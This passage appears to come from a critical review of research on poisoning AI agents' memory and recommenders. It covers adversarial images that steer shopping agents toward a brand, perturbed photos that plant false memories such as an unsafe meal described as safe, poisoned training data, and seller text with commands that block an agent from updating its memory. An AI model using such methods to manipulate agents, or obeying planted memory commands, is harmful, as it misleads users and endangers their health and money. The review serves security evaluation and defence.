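Visual Inception also did better than earlier attacks that Qian adapted to the same simulated shop. CrossFire reached an ASR-M of 61.2%, MM-PoisonRAG 58.4% and a plain pixel attack 28.5%. Qian credits the lead over CrossFire partly to optimising for future retrieval, which is plausible. Qian also cites the persistence of memories and the delayed effect, but these might make an attack harder to notice and would not make a search more likely to return the image. Qian never removes one of the losses and repeats the test, so the results don't show which parts of the method matter. The comparison also omits the budgets and surrogate encoders that the rival attacks used.

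### When the attacker doesn't know the encoder

The budget and overlap results are all for a favourable encoder. To see how much the choice of encoder matters, Qian optimised images on one encoder and tested them on another. The table gives the ASR-M for each pair of encoders.

| Optimised on | Tested on CLIP | Tested on SigLIP | Tested on OpenCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 82.3% | 68.4% | 71.2% |
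| SigLIP | 65.7% | 79.8% | 69.3% |
| OpenCLIP | 70.1% | 67.9% | 81.5% |
| All three | 78.9% | 76.2% | 79.4% |

When the encoders match, the average is 81.2%, about 12 points above the 68.8% for mismatched pairs.

The headline result of 82.3% is the same as both the figure for images optimised and tested on CLIP and the result at full query overlap. But the attack described in the method section combines three encoders, and it reached only 78.9% on CLIP. The headline result therefore seems to apply to an attacker who has picked the right encoder, optimised on it alone and foreseen the requests. Even the 78.9% does not measure performance against an unfamiliar encoder, because CLIP was one of the three used for the optimisation.

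A second duplicate figure is harder to explain. Qian describes one test protocol with a fixed memory bank and another, meant to be more realistic, in which the bank's contents change and the attacker faces a restricted interface. For images optimised on SigLIP and tested on CLIP, the paper reports an ASR-M of 65.7% under both. Two experiments could produce the same number to one decimal place, but one measurement may also appear twice. Until someone resolves this, the 65.7% is weak evidence that the attack survives realistic changes to the memory.

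Zhang, Jha and colleagues had earlier tried an attack on Amazon's Titan, a commercial encoder whose workings are secret. By combining images prepared on public encoders with repeated queries to Titan, they achieved the intended match in 42% of their image-classification examples. In that task, the software picks the label closest to the image, much like a search that returns a single item. Secrecy alone didn't prevent the attack, but the result is from 2023 and is little evidence about current commercial encoders.

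#### Do different encoders protect a memory?

If poisoned images transfer poorly between very different encoders, a developer could defend a memory bank by choosing an unusual encoder or by requiring two encoders to agree. Qian argues that this helps. Against DINOv2, an encoder trained on images without captions, the attack's ASR-M reportedly fell by 30 points, which would leave it at about 51% if measured from the matched average. Requiring CLIP and DINOv2 to agree on what to retrieve lowered ASR-M further in exploratory tests, but also made the recommendations worse.

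None of these DINOv2 results appears in a table, and Qian doesn't explain how the test worked. DINOv2 was not trained to match pictures with text, so it can't directly compare a stored photo with a typed request. The system must have used some intermediate step, such as comparing the photo with product pictures, and that step could account for part of the 30 points.

Bouzidi and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion about encoder diversity. They tested the CLIP-optimised images from their attack, Lucid, on three memory systems, AUGUSTUS, NGMemory and UniversalRAG, changing only the retrieval encoder. Their default model for answering questions was GPT-4o-mini. With GME as the encoder, at least 80% of test questions retrieved the poisoned entry on all three systems, and 45% to 60% of the answers contained the false claim. With SigLIP, retrieval of the poisoned entry fell to 15% to 45% on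 AUGUSTUS and NGMemory.

The SigLIP result weakens their conclusion that diversity offers little protection, since changing the encoder reduced retrieval on two of the three systems. They attribute the drop to SigLIP's different training objective and consider GME an even harder test because, they say, it is trained in a fundamentally different way. But their appendix describes GME as trained contrastively on image-text pairs, as CLIP was. This similarity may explain why the images transferred to GME so well. It would also fit the poor transfer to DINOv2, but not Qian's finding that images optimised on CLIP lost only 14 points on SigLIP.

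The Lucid test has a further problem, because the stored entries contain text as well as images. In the allergy scenario, the user's stored message asks the agent to remember her allergies, and the later test question mentions an allergy and a photo of a dish. A search might well return that entry whatever the picture showed. Bouzidi and colleagues found direct evidence of this when they tried a filter that blocked 17 of 20 false captions. Retrieval on AUGUSTUS stayed at 75%, which they attributed to the remaining text. They don't report how often the same message came up when stored with the unaltered photo, which they would need to isolate the image's contribution. High retrieval with GME could therefore mean that the perturbation transferred, that GME gave more weight to the words, or both.

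Lucid's encoder test is also small. The rates Bouzidi and colleagues quote for it are all multiples of 5%, which suggests about 20 questions per setting, so one question would change a result by five percentage points.

The two studies suggest that some changes of encoder make the attack considerably harder, but they give a developer little reason to trust an encoder simply because its design is unusual. A developer has to test a particular encoder to know whether it resists the attack, using the same text with both the altered and the unaltered image.

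### How much a larger bank helps

A poisoned image also has to outrank everything else in the memory bank, and a larger bank is likely to contain more good matches. Qian says that attacks appear to succeed less often as banks grow, an effect the paper calls dilution, but that the success rate remains "non-trivial". The paper doesn't give the bank sizes tested or the success rates, and it notes that production systems may contain millions of memories.

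A rough calculation with invented values shows how dilution might look if the similarities between stored items and a request follow a bell curve with a mean of 0.18 and a standard deviation of 0.03. In a bank of 100 items, the fifth-best score would be about 0.23, as in the worked example. It would be about 0.28 among 10,000 items and 0.31 among a million. The living-room photo, at 0.31, would comfortably make the top five in the first two banks and be borderline in the third.

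The similarity score a poisoned image must beat rises slowly as the memory bank grows, because each further gain in similarity is much rarer than the last. Real banks may behave differently, depending on what they contain. A furniture shop's pooled memory would hold thousands of photos of home offices, which would score well for this request. A bank full of holiday pictures would be easy to outrank, however large it was.

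A larger memory bank would most hinder an attacker who doesn't know the encoder and achieves only a small increase in similarity, but would hardly hinder one who knows the encoder. If Dou and colleagues' result of 0.86 carried over to a memory bank, a poisoned image would rank first even among millions of genuine photos.

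## How a retrieved image changes a shopping recommendation

After the search returns the living-room photo, the agent has to turn it into a recommendation. The shopper asked for a desk and did not mention Brand X. Qian built a simulated shop called ShopBench-Agent to measure how often a stored photo still changes the answer.

### The simulated shop

ShopBench-Agent has 1,000 sessions: 500 for general shopping, 300 for interior design and 200 for travel planning. In each, a scripted user talks to the agent over several turns. The main model, LLaMA-3.2-Vision-90B-Instruct, runs with some randomness, so the same request can produce different answers. Qian reports averages over five runs.

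The agent follows the ReAct pattern, in which the model writes down its reasoning, calls a tool, reads the result and continues. Its tools search for products, compare them and recommend one. With the living-room photo among the five retrieved memories, the model might reason that a new desk should match the furniture the shopper already owns, search for Brand X desks, compare three of them and recommend the cheapest.

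In that version the photo influences which desks get compared. All three candidates are from Brand X, so even a fair comparison ends with a Brand X desk. If the photo influenced only the comparison, other brands would still be on the list and one of them could win on price. Qian doesn't report which step the photo usually influenced, though an operator would want to know which step to protect.

The headline results may also cover only the 500 shopping sessions, half of the total. Qian reports results by domain for agents protected by the paper's defence, but not for undefended agents. With the defence, the memory-attributed success rate (ASR-M) was 8.3% for e-commerce, 10.2% for interior design and 11.8% for travel. The average weighted by number of sessions is 9.6%, but the main results table gives an overall figure of 8.3%, the same as for e-commerce alone. The undefended figures in that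 table are therefore probably for shopping sessions only.

### Counting hits

To decide whether an attack succeeded, Qian compares the agent's final recommendation $R$ with a description of the attacker's goal $G$. A text encoder turns both into embeddings, and the recommendation counts as a hit if their cosine similarity is above 0.75. The goal-hit rate (GHR) is the share of hits among all pairs of request and recommendation in the test set $\mathcal{D}$:

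$$\mathrm{GHR} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|} \sum_{(Q,R)\in\mathcal{D}} \mathbf{1}\big[\cos(E_{text}(R),\, E_{text}(G)) > 0.75\big]$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the condition in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Without any defence, GHR was 85.1%.

Some of these hits would have happened without an attack, because the shop sells Brand X desks and one of them may suit the request. ASR-M, which excludes such cases, is 82.3%. The difference of 2.8 percentage points is the share of requests for which the agent recommended the target but Qian did not attribute the recommendation to the photo.

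The similarity threshold affects the results more than this correction does. Qian found that moving it between 0.70 and 0.80 changed GHR by about 8 points in either direction, so the same recommendations could yield a GHR from roughly 77% to 93%. The ranking of the methods stayed the same, and Qian recommends using GHR mainly to compare methods. Text similarity is also an odd way to recognise a brand, because a sentence recommending a white Brand Y desk with two drawers may have nearly the same embedding as one recommending a matching Brand X desk. Looking up the recommended product's brand in the catalogue would have avoided this problem, at least where the goal was a brand.

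The paper also reports two less informative measures. Hijack depth averaged 4.2 conversation turns for the undefended agent. A "reasoning consistency score" was 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1, but Qian gives no formula for it.

Qian also ran earlier attacks in the same shop, adapting them where necessary:

| Attack | GHR | ASR-M |
|---|---|---|
| Visual Inception | 85.1% | 82.3% |
| AgentPoison | 71.2% | 67.8% |
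| CrossFire | 64.8% | 61.2% |
| MM-PoisonRAG | 62.1% | 58.4% |
| Medusa-style attack | 57.8% | 54.2% |
| Plain pixel attack | 31.2% | 28.5% |

The runner-up, AgentPoison, poisons an agent's memory with text. It beat every image attack except Qian's Visual Inception. This fits the evidence from MemVenom that written content can account for much of an attack's effect. An attacker who can write text into the memory bank would gain only about 14 points by switching to Visual Inception. The image has the advantage when the attacker can't add text, or when someone reads the text before storing it.

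### How a living room can suggest a brand

The least explained part of the attack is how the retrieved photo influences the model that writes the answer. That model receives the photo but not its altered embedding, and the optimisation did not use it. Schlarmann and Hein, by contrast, needed a model's full weights to control what it would say about a picture.

The perturbation may transfer from CLIP to the agent's vision-language model. Many of these models use an image encoder trained on pictures and captions, much as CLIP was, so the model might also interpret the altered photo as Brand X furniture. Alternatively, the agent's search tool may use the retrieved photo to look up similar products. The altered embedding would then bring up Brand X products directly, regardless of how the model interpreted the photo. Qian doesn't say whether the search tool accepts images.

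The results for other models offer a clue. Qian replaced LLaMA with three commercial models and measured ASR-M again:

| Model answering the request | ASR-M |
|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-Vision-90B | 82.3% |
| GPT-4V | 79.5% |
| Qwen-VL-Max | 76.8% |
| Claude-3.5-Sonnet | 74.2% |

The attack lost at most 8 points across these four models, which come from different companies and which the attacker had not optimised on. By comparison, images optimised on CLIP lost 14 points when the memory bank switched to SigLIP. If the attack depended on each model seeing Brand X in the photo, the results would probably differ more between models. The small differences are easier to explain if part of the influence comes through something all four agents share, such as the search tool.

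This is only an inference, but an experimenter could easily test it by restricting the search tool to text. If ASR-M then fell sharply, a developer could remove most of the danger by not using old photos in product searches. If it stayed near 80%, the models would be inferring a brand from a picture of a living room, which would be harder to fix.

### Did the photo cause the recommendation?

Qian uses three checks to support attributing the hits to memory. In one, Qian removed the target products from the catalogue. If the agent still recommended something similar from the target brand or category, Qian attributed the original hit to the memory. If the agent recommended an alternative instead, Qian attributed the hit to genuine relevance. GHR fell by 4.2 points on average, which suggests that about 5% of hits were genuine matches.

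The rule behind this check is hard to defend because it can err in both directions. Our shopper asked for a desk, so an agent with no poisoned memory would also recommend a desk, yet the rule would count any product from the same category as evidence of an attack. And if the photo had steered the agent towards one particular Brand X desk, and that desk was no longer on sale, the rule would count a switch to another brand as evidence that the photo had played no part. The check can reveal whether the influence extends beyond a single product, but showing that the photo caused it requires running the agent without the photo.

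The second check uses the reasoning that the model writes between tool calls. In 78.3% of the successful attacks attributed to memory, this text referred to concepts from the poisoned image that the user's request had not mentioned. Qian calls this causal evidence. It suggests that the model took in the photo and didn't recommend the attacker's brand by chance, but an agent would also mention the oak floor or the grey sofa in an unaltered photo, since photos are stored so that it can use such details. Qian doesn't report how many of the references were to the attacker's goal, or how often an agent with clean memories makes similar ones. A model's written reasoning is also an unreliable guide to what determined its answer.

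For the third check, three people judged whether the recommendation in each of 500 attack cases looked "naturally relevant" or "suspiciously promoted". They agreed well, with a kappa of 0.81 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce), and 78.1% of cases counted as successful attacks through memory. Qian considers this close to the automated 82.3%, which is true if the 500 cases included failed attacks. If they were all hits, the comparable automated figure would be 97%, because ASR-M covers 82.3 of every 85.1 hits.

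People can judge whether a recommendation fits a request, but they can't tell which stored item produced it. Qian also doesn't mention including any unpoisoned recommendations among the 500, so we don't know how often the judges would have called ordinary advice suspicious. If the judges are right, a weakness of the attack is that the resulting advice is often conspicuous even though the altered photo isn't, at least to someone who has been asked to look for promotion.

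#### Removing the photo

Better evidence comes from a removal test, which runs the agent again without one retrieved memory to see whether the answer changes. Qian defines the influence of a poisoned memory $m$ in this way:

$$\Delta(m) = \mathbb{E}_Q\Big[\mathbf{1}[G \in \mathrm{Agent}(Q, \mathcal{M})] - \mathbf{1}[G \in \mathrm{Agent}(Q, \mathcal{M}\setminus\{m\})]\Big]$$

Here $\mathrm{Agent}(Q, \mathcal{M})$ is the agent's output for request $Q$ with the memory bank $\mathcal{M}$, and $\mathcal{M}\setminus\{m\}$ is the same bank without the poisoned photo $m$. The expression is the rate at which the agent reaches the attacker's goal with the photo, minus the rate without it. Qian reports that removing one poisoned memory lowered GHR by 75.4 points, from 85.1% to 9.7%.

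This result supports the main claim but does not fit the reported ASR-M. Per 1,000 requests, 851 lead to Brand X when the photo is in the bank, and 97 do when it isn't. If the photo never turns the agent away from Brand X, it accounts for the other 754, or 75.4%. An ASR-M of 82.3% would require 823, which is possible only if 69 of the 97 requests that lead to Brand X without the photo stop doing so when it is present. That would be strange for an image designed to promote Brand X. Randomness between runs doesn't explain the difference either, because even if the two runs were completely independent, only about 768 hits would disappear when the photo was removed.

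Qian doesn't report how often an agent with clean memories recommends the target, and the other results imply different rates. GHR exceeds ASR-M by 2.7 to 3.7 points for all six attacks in the comparison, which suggests that about 3% of requests would lead to the target anyway. The catalogue check suggests about 4%, and the removal test suggests 9.7%. Qian also reports a GHR of 9.7% for an agent protected by the paper's defence, so the 75.4 points may describe the effect of the defence and not a separate experiment.

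Whichever baseline is right, it is small compared with 85.1%. The reported data support a causal effect of roughly 75 to 82 percentage points in this simulation, and the lower end seems more likely for a single image.

Two poisoned images may have a larger effect than one. Removing both lowered GHR by 82.1 points, 6.7 more than removing one. Qian takes this as a sign that the images reinforce each other. The paper doesn't give the starting rate for this test, so it is unclear whether two images succeeded more often or their removal left fewer accidental hits.

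#### Separating the noise from the picture

Removing a memory removes its harmless content along with the perturbation. If the shopper's living room already looked like a page from Brand X's catalogue, an unaltered photo might also lead the agent to Brand X. Isolating the perturbation's effect requires running the agent with the original photo in the memory bank, and again with a copy carrying random noise of the same strength. Qian's definition of ASR-M mentions "clean-control checks", but the paper doesn't describe them or give their results.

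*Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (2026) used such controls to test a different shopping attack. It ran agents through 200 scenarios modelled on Amazon, eBay and Taobao, each offering one expensive item and one cheap one. Mobile-Agent-v2, running the older model Qwen-VL-Chat, chose the expensive item in 4% of scenarios with clean images and 7% with random noise. With optimised noise of the same maximum strength (8/255), it did so in 82%. The increase from 7% to 82% therefore comes from the optimised pattern, not from a general loss of image quality. The outcome is also clearer than Qian's because it depends only on which item the agent picks, not on a similarity threshold.

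In *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish*, the attacker had access to the agent's model and targeted an immediate choice between two products. The attack shows that small changes to an image can redirect a purchase decision, but it does not show that this works when the image is retrieved from a memory bank and the attacker has never seen the model.

### What the simulated shop leaves out

Qian acknowledges that the users in ShopBench-Agent are simplified. They follow scripts, while real shoppers change their minds, contradict themselves and object to suggestions they don't like. The simulation also leaves out the cost of an attack and a platform's ordinary safeguards, such as limits on uploads. All the results come from this one environment. In the July 2026 version of the paper, Qian lists the settings and random seeds but doesn't promise the complete prompts, so anyone repeating the experiment may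 have to write some of them.

Scripted requests may also make the attack look easier than it is. A request like "I need a desk for my home office" lets the agent choose any brand, but a request for a desk under 120 centimetres wide, with a drawer, for less than $200, might rule out every Brand X model. A better test could start from *MMShopBench* (2026), a benchmark built from the logs of real shopping conversations that include images. Annotators recorded what each customer intended to buy and which requirements a product had to meet, and the benchmark measures how well agents satisfy those requirements. Adding poisoned photos to its conversations would show whether an agent recommends the promoted brand even when it fails the customer's requirements, or only when several products meet them.

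The second case, in which an attack only breaks ties, is also worth measuring because such an attack could still be profitable and would be harder to notice. *Preference Redirection via Attention Concentration* (2026) isolates this case by showing an agent five products from the requested category without prices, so that every choice is acceptable. An agent with no preference would pick each product about 20% of the time, and Qian's results lack such a baseline. The attacker has the models' weights and targets product images rather than memories, but the study covers newer systems, including Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct and GLM-4.6V-Flash.

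Qian's four models date from 2023 and 2024. The published results don't show whether newer models would be harder to steer, because they recognise that a photo of a sofa is little help in recommending a desk, or easier, because they make more use of visual details.

The experiments also end at the recommendation, before any simulated customer buys anything. Qian doesn't measure whether the promoted desk costs more or suits the shopper less, so an 85.1% GHR doesn't measure lost money. Some shoppers would ignore the advice or would have been happy with Brand X anyway. The harm depends on how much worse the promoted product is than the one the agent would otherwise have suggested.

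### Poisoning the training data instead

Attackers can also corrupt a recommender through the data it learns from. *VENOMREC* (Guan, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes such an attack on VIP5, a recommender that combines a small language model with CLIP's image embeddings. The attacker uses a few customer accounts to submit reviews and pictures of a product. When the shop next fine-tunes its model on customer data, the model learns to recommend that product more widely.

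The VenomRec attack first averages the embeddings of best-selling products in the same category as the promoted product, on the theory that popular products share features. It aims to move the promoted product's embedding to this average. VenomRec then finds the words and image patches that most affect how the model combines text and picture, and changes both in small steps. After each round, it recalculates which words and patches matter, so that changes to the text take account of changes to the image, and vice versa.

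Guan and colleagues measured the share of ordinary users who had the target product among their top 20 recommendations. It was zero before the attack and averaged 73% afterwards, across three sets of Amazon products and two test settings. In the paper's few-shot setting, the target was in the top 20 for 72% of users in the clothing data, but in the top five for only 12%. When the attacker controlled 0.05% of user accounts, the target reached the top five for about 3% of the other users. When the attacker controlled 0.7%, it reached the top five for 85%.

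Coordinating the text and image edits made the attack more effective. In the clothing data, placing the target in the compromised accounts' histories alongside popular products brought it into the top 20 for 27% of users. Adding image edits raised this to 42%, separate text edits to 56%, and coordinated edits to 72%. The best attack that changed only images reached 13% on the same data. Guan and colleagues argue that when only the text or only the image has been altered, the other keeps the model's interpretation roughly correct. If that also holds for memory agents, an accurate caption stored beside the living-room photo might offer some protection, but VIP5 works so differently from those agents that this is only a suggestion.

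A real customer might not be able to carry out the image part of VenomRec. The method adjusts the numerical features of image patches, and the experiments used embeddings computed in advance. An attacker who uploads a photo controls only its pixels and would have to find pixels that produce the adjusted features. Guan and colleagues report image-quality scores, but they don't describe a test that starts from an uploaded file.

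VenomRec is also harder to undo than Visual Inception, because deleting a poisoned review after training doesn't change the model. The shop has to restore an older version of the model or train it again. A shop that never trains on customer uploads is safe from VenomRec but could still be vulnerable to Visual Inception.

### Corrupting a recommender's memory with words

DrunkAgent requires no images or training. Yang, Yu and colleagues (2025) used it in *Get the Agents Drunk* to attack AgentCF, a recommender in which each product has its own agent with a written memory. The memory starts as the product's description and changes as the agent learns which customers like it. For example, the memory for a CD described as a classic might gain a note that mostly progressive rock fans enjoy it. Sellers write the descriptions, so a dishonest seller can choose the memory's starting text.

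The attack combines text that promotes the product with instructions that preserve that text. Yang and colleagues had GPT-4 draft ten versions of the promotional text, then repeatedly recombined and polished the ones that led a surrogate recommender running Llama 3 8B to rank the product highest. The product's agent would otherwise gradually replace the seller's text with what it learned from customers, so the attacker adds instructions that stop the agent from updating its memory.

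Yang and colleagues tested the attack on recommenders running GPT-3.5-turbo, which ranked ten products, including the target, for each customer. On the CD data, AgentCF ranked the target first for 5 of 99 customers (5.1%) before the attack and 40 (40.4%) after it. That share rose from 3.1% to 24.5% for office products and from 4.1% to 22.7% for musical instruments. A version of the recommender that retrieves relevant memories was less vulnerable than AgentCF on all three datasets, but its share still rose to between 13% and 31%.

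The attack usually either put the CD first or left it outside the top three. After the attack, the CD ranked first for 40.4% of customers and in the top three for 43.4%, so it came second or third for only 3%. Ordinary promotion would probably lift a product a few places for many customers. This pattern suggests instead that the model either followed the planted text or was unaffected by it.

Yang and colleagues describe their text as inconspicuous because it scores as fluent under a language model. Fluency is a weak test of whether people would notice the text, since the part that blocks updates consists of direct commands to the model, which a moderator reading the description would probably find odd. The paper's current version, *DrunkAgent* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), still presents the attack as stealthy.

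The success rates of these attacks measure different things:

| Attack | Model | What counts as success | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual Inception | LLaMA-3.2-Vision-90B | Recommendation resembles the goal | Not reported | 85.1% |
| VenomRec | VIP5 (T5-small) | Target in the top 20 | 0% | 73% on average |
| DrunkAgent | GPT-3.5-turbo | Target first out of ten | 5.1% | 40.4% |

DrunkAgent's 40.4% is the lowest result in the table, but DrunkAgent measured a baseline and set a stricter goal than a place in the top 20. Unlike Qian's experiments, it also shows the effect of altering a shared memory. AgentCF's recommender consults the same text about a product for every customer, so the seller's edit to one description changed the ranking for dozens of people whose own histories the seller had never touched.

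## How altered images give an assistant false memories

A shopper given a biased recommendation can still look at other desks, but an assistant with a false memory gives wrong information about the user's past and builds later advice on the error. Bouzidi and colleagues designed their attack, Lucid, to cause such errors. They distinguish two cases by what else the memory bank contains.

In the existing-context case, the altered image replaces a photo in a conversation whose text describes a real event. For example, a user photographs a healthy lunch and discusses it with a personal assistant. The attacker alters the photo so that software interprets it as a high-calorie meal. The text still records that the lunch took place, which makes the entry look trustworthy. When the user later asks for nutrition advice, the assistant retrieves the photo and bases its advice partly on a meal the user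 never ate.

In the new-topic case, the altered image introduces a subject the user has never discussed with the assistant. Suppose a woman with a dairy allergy uploads a photo of pesto pasta with Parmesan and asks the assistant to remember her allergies. An attacker has altered the photo so that the assistant identifies the dish as a bowl of fresh fruit. When she later asks whether the dish was safe for her, the assistant says yes, and nothing else in its memory contradicts the answer. The attack succeeds only if she trusts the assistant over her own recollection, which is unlikely an hour after lunch but plausible months later, when she wants to order the dish again.

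### From a wrong answer to an altered photo

Lucid begins by choosing a target, a picture whose content the assistant should later report in place of the real content. The candidates come from ShareGPT4V, a public collection of images with detailed captions. For a question $q$ with the correct answer $a$, each candidate $p$ receives a score:

$$S(p) = \Phi_R + 2\,\Phi_{contra} - 0.5\,\Phi_C$$

$\Phi_R$ estimates how well the candidate would rank in a search for $q$. $\Phi_C$ is the similarity between the candidate's caption and the correct answer, added up over two text encoders. The term with the largest weight measures contradiction:

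$$\Phi_{contra} = \max_{s \in \mathcal{A}(q)} \mathrm{sim}(c_p, s) - \mathrm{sim}(c_p, a)$$

Here $c_p$ is the candidate's caption, and $\mathcal{A}(q)$ is a set of up to five wrong answers that a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, proposes. The score is positive when the caption is closer to one of the wrong answers than to the right one.

In an example with invented numbers, a user ate a salad. A picture of a cheeseburger has $\Phi_R = 0.45$, $\Phi_{contra} = 0.15$ and $\Phi_C = 1.10$, for a total of 0.20. A picture of a different salad might rank slightly better in a search, with $\Phi_R = 0.50$, but it would do no harm. Its $\Phi_{contra}$ is −0.16 and its $\Phi_C$ is 1.48, for a total of −0.56. Lucid also rejects most captions that fail to name one of the wrong answers or that contain the right one.

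The next stage pairs the target with a source image, which is the picture people will see. For example, the pasta is a source and the fruit bowl is its target. In the existing-context case, the source is the user's own photo. In the new-topic case, the experimenters add a turn with a source picture from the collection and a standard message, such as a request to remember the user's allergies.

The last stage perturbs the source $x_s$ until public encoders place it near the target picture $x^*$ and its caption $c^*$:

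$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le 16/255}\ \mathcal{L}_{OT}(x_s+\delta,\, x^*) + \lambda_{txt}\,\mathrm{sim}\big(E_{img}(x_s+\delta),\, E_{txt}(c^*)\big)$$

The first term comes from FOA-Attack, a method introduced in *Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Feature Optimal Alignment* (2025). FOA-Attack's success rate ranged from 28.4% to 95.6% across five closed models. Lucid adds the second term, in which $E_{img}$ and $E_{txt}$ are CLIP's image and text encoders. This term is meant to make captioning models describe the photo in the target's words, which matters for systems that store descriptions.

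$\mathcal{L}_{OT}$ compares the pictures both as wholes and in parts. It groups the features of each picture into ten clusters, then pairs the clusters across pictures using optimal transport, which finds the matching with the smallest total difference. According to Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, an attack that matches only the overall embedding can capture the gist of a target but miss its details. They also found a weakness in FOA-Attack, which pairs every cluster even when the other picture contains nothing similar. Their revised version relaxes this requirement, and they report that it beats earlier attacks on both open and closed models. Lucid's results therefore don't represent the strongest perturbation now available.

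The optimisation runs for 1,000 steps of 0.5/255 on three CLIP models.

### The test conversations

The conversations come from *Mem-Gallery* (Bei, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which introduced a benchmark for testing long-term memory for text and images. The benchmark contains 240 sessions, 1,003 images in the conversations and 1,711 questions. Bouzidi and colleagues used five of its fictional users, who together have 68 sessions and 346 questions. One is a new father who shares pictures of baby gear and commuter bikes, and another is a designer furnishing her first home. Sessions can be months apart. The questions ask the assistant to find a picture, recall a fact, put events in order or recognise that a subject never came up.

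Bei and colleagues' results show why developers keep images despite the risk. With Qwen2.5-VL-7B as the answering model, MuRAG, which stores the images themselves, had an F1 score (a measure of word overlap with the correct answer) of 0.70. The best of eight text-only systems scored 0.62, even with high-quality captions.

Lucid's tests cover five memory systems. MuRAG, NGMemory, AUGUSTUS and UniversalRAG keep the raw images, while Mem0 converts them to written facts. UniversalRAG also uses a language model to decide whether each request needs stored text, stored images or neither. Bouzidi and colleagues compare three conditions. The clean condition leaves the conversations unchanged, and the perturbed condition stores the altered source photo. The oracle condition stores the real target picture, such as an actual photo of a fruit bowl in place of the pasta. They intended the oracle as an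 upper limit on what a perturbation could achieve.

### When the text describes the real event

In the existing-context case, Bouzidi and colleagues report an average success rate of 61.6% for perturbed images, compared with 67.9% for the oracle. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, answered the questions. They count an answer as a success if it is "visually similar" to the attacker's target. The last column below gives the share of answers that another model, GPT-4o-mini, marked correct in the clean and perturbed conditions.

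| Memory system | Altered image retrieved | Reported success | Correct answers, clean → perturbed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuRAG | 91.7% | 81.5% | 72.6% → 53.0% |
| UniversalRAG | 89.2% | 79.3% | 75.2% → 59.6% |
| Mem0 | 69.5% | 61.8% | 62.1% → 50.0% |
| AUGUSTUS | 54.4% | 48.3% | 65.6% → 53.0% |
| NGMemory | 41.9% | 37.2% | 77.8% → 57.1% |

In all five rows, the reported success rate is 89% of the retrieval rate, to within a tenth of a percentage point. Systems as different as MuRAG and Mem0 are unlikely to turn retrieved images into false answers at the same rate, so the success rate doesn't seem to be measured from their answers. It is more likely the retrieval rate multiplied by a fixed share of images that GPT-4o interprets as their targets. For the oracle, the success rate equals the retrieval rate "by construction", according to the appendix, so 67.9% is only how often the systems retrieved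 the false picture. The figure for GPT-4o with UniversalRAG is also inconsistent, at 89.2% in the appendix and 79.3% in the main results.

The correct-answer column is better evidence of harm. The perturbed images lowered the share of correct answers by 16 percentage points on average, and the oracle images by 17.5. The loss is substantial, but a wrong answer isn't necessarily the one the attacker wanted. Bouzidi and colleagues say the drop was moderate because the assistant could answer some questions from the text alone. They expect larger losses in navigation or medical imaging, which they did not test.

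An assistant that retrieves an entry whose text and picture disagree has to weigh one against the other. *The Illusion of Grounding* (2026) compares models with an ideal observer, which adds up the evidence from each source. For two possibilities $A$ (the user ate a salad) and $B$ (he ate a burger), with text $t$ and image $v$, the rule is

$$\log\frac{P(A\mid t,v)}{P(B\mid t,v)} = \log\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} + \log\frac{P(t\mid A)}{P(t\mid B)} + \log\frac{P(v\mid A)}{P(v\mid B)}$$

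If a salad and a burger are equally likely beforehand, and the text favours the salad by 4 to 1 while the image favours the burger by 20 to 1, then the combined odds favour the burger by 5 to 1. A perturbation changes the image's odds by making misleading visual evidence look clear.

Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026) report in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers* that real models apply a biased version of this rule. They found that a model can follow the text even though it gives images more weight. If the text favours the salad by 100 to 1 and the image favours the burger by 5 to 1, counting the visual evidence twice raises the burger's odds only to 25 to 1, so the model still chooses the salad. A user who writes "I had a chicken salad" may therefore have more protection than one who writes "here's my lunch".

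The assistant is unlikely to point out the disagreement. Bei and colleagues tested 13 memory systems on yes-or-no questions about contradictions between new information and existing memory. With Qwen2.5-VL-7B, all 13 answered 32% to 37% of the questions correctly, below the roughly 50% expected from random guessing.

### When nothing contradicts the image

In the new-topic case, the attack succeeds if the answer contains the planted claim. Each claim is a false place name, a false author's name, an unsafe meal described as safe, or an unsafe exercise described as safe after surgery. Bouzidi and colleagues report an average success rate of 58.4% with GPT-4o, although the five rates in their table average 58.8%.

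| Memory system | Altered image retrieved | Success, oracle | Success, perturbed |
|---|---|---|---|
| NGMemory | 100% | 87.5% | 81.3% |
| MuRAG | 100% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| UniversalRAG | 93.8% | 56.3% | 56.3% |
| AUGUSTUS | 62.5% | 43.8% | 43.8% |
| Mem0 | 87.5% | 31.3% | 37.5% |

Mem0 retrieved the planted entry for most questions but rarely gave the planted answer. This fits its design, in which a model must describe the altered photo as the target before the false claim can enter the store. AUGUSTUS often failed to retrieve the altered photo, but usually gave the planted answer when it succeeded.

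According to the appendix, Bouzidi and colleagues planted four pictures per category for each fictional user, which gives 16 questions per user and 80 for all five. Every rate in the table is a multiple of 1/16, so the GPT-4o results appear to cover only one user. With 16 questions, the 95% confidence interval is about 57% to 93% for NGMemory's 81.3%, and about 18% to 61% for Mem0's 37.5%. The systems may well differ, but their ranking is uncertain.

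Converted into counts, the perturbed images and the oracle images each succeeded in 47 of 80 trials across the five systems. Disguising the images therefore didn't lower the attack's overall success rate in this test.

#### Retrieving the image and acting on it

Bouzidi and colleagues then kept UniversalRAG as the memory system and changed the model that answers. All five models date from 2024 or 2025.

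| Answering model | Altered image retrieved | Success, oracle | Success, perturbed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.8% | 68.8% | 81.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93.8% | 43.8% | 62.5% |
| GPT-4o | 93.8% | 56.3% | 56.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 93.8% | 62.5% | 56.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 90.0% | 56.3% | 48.8% |

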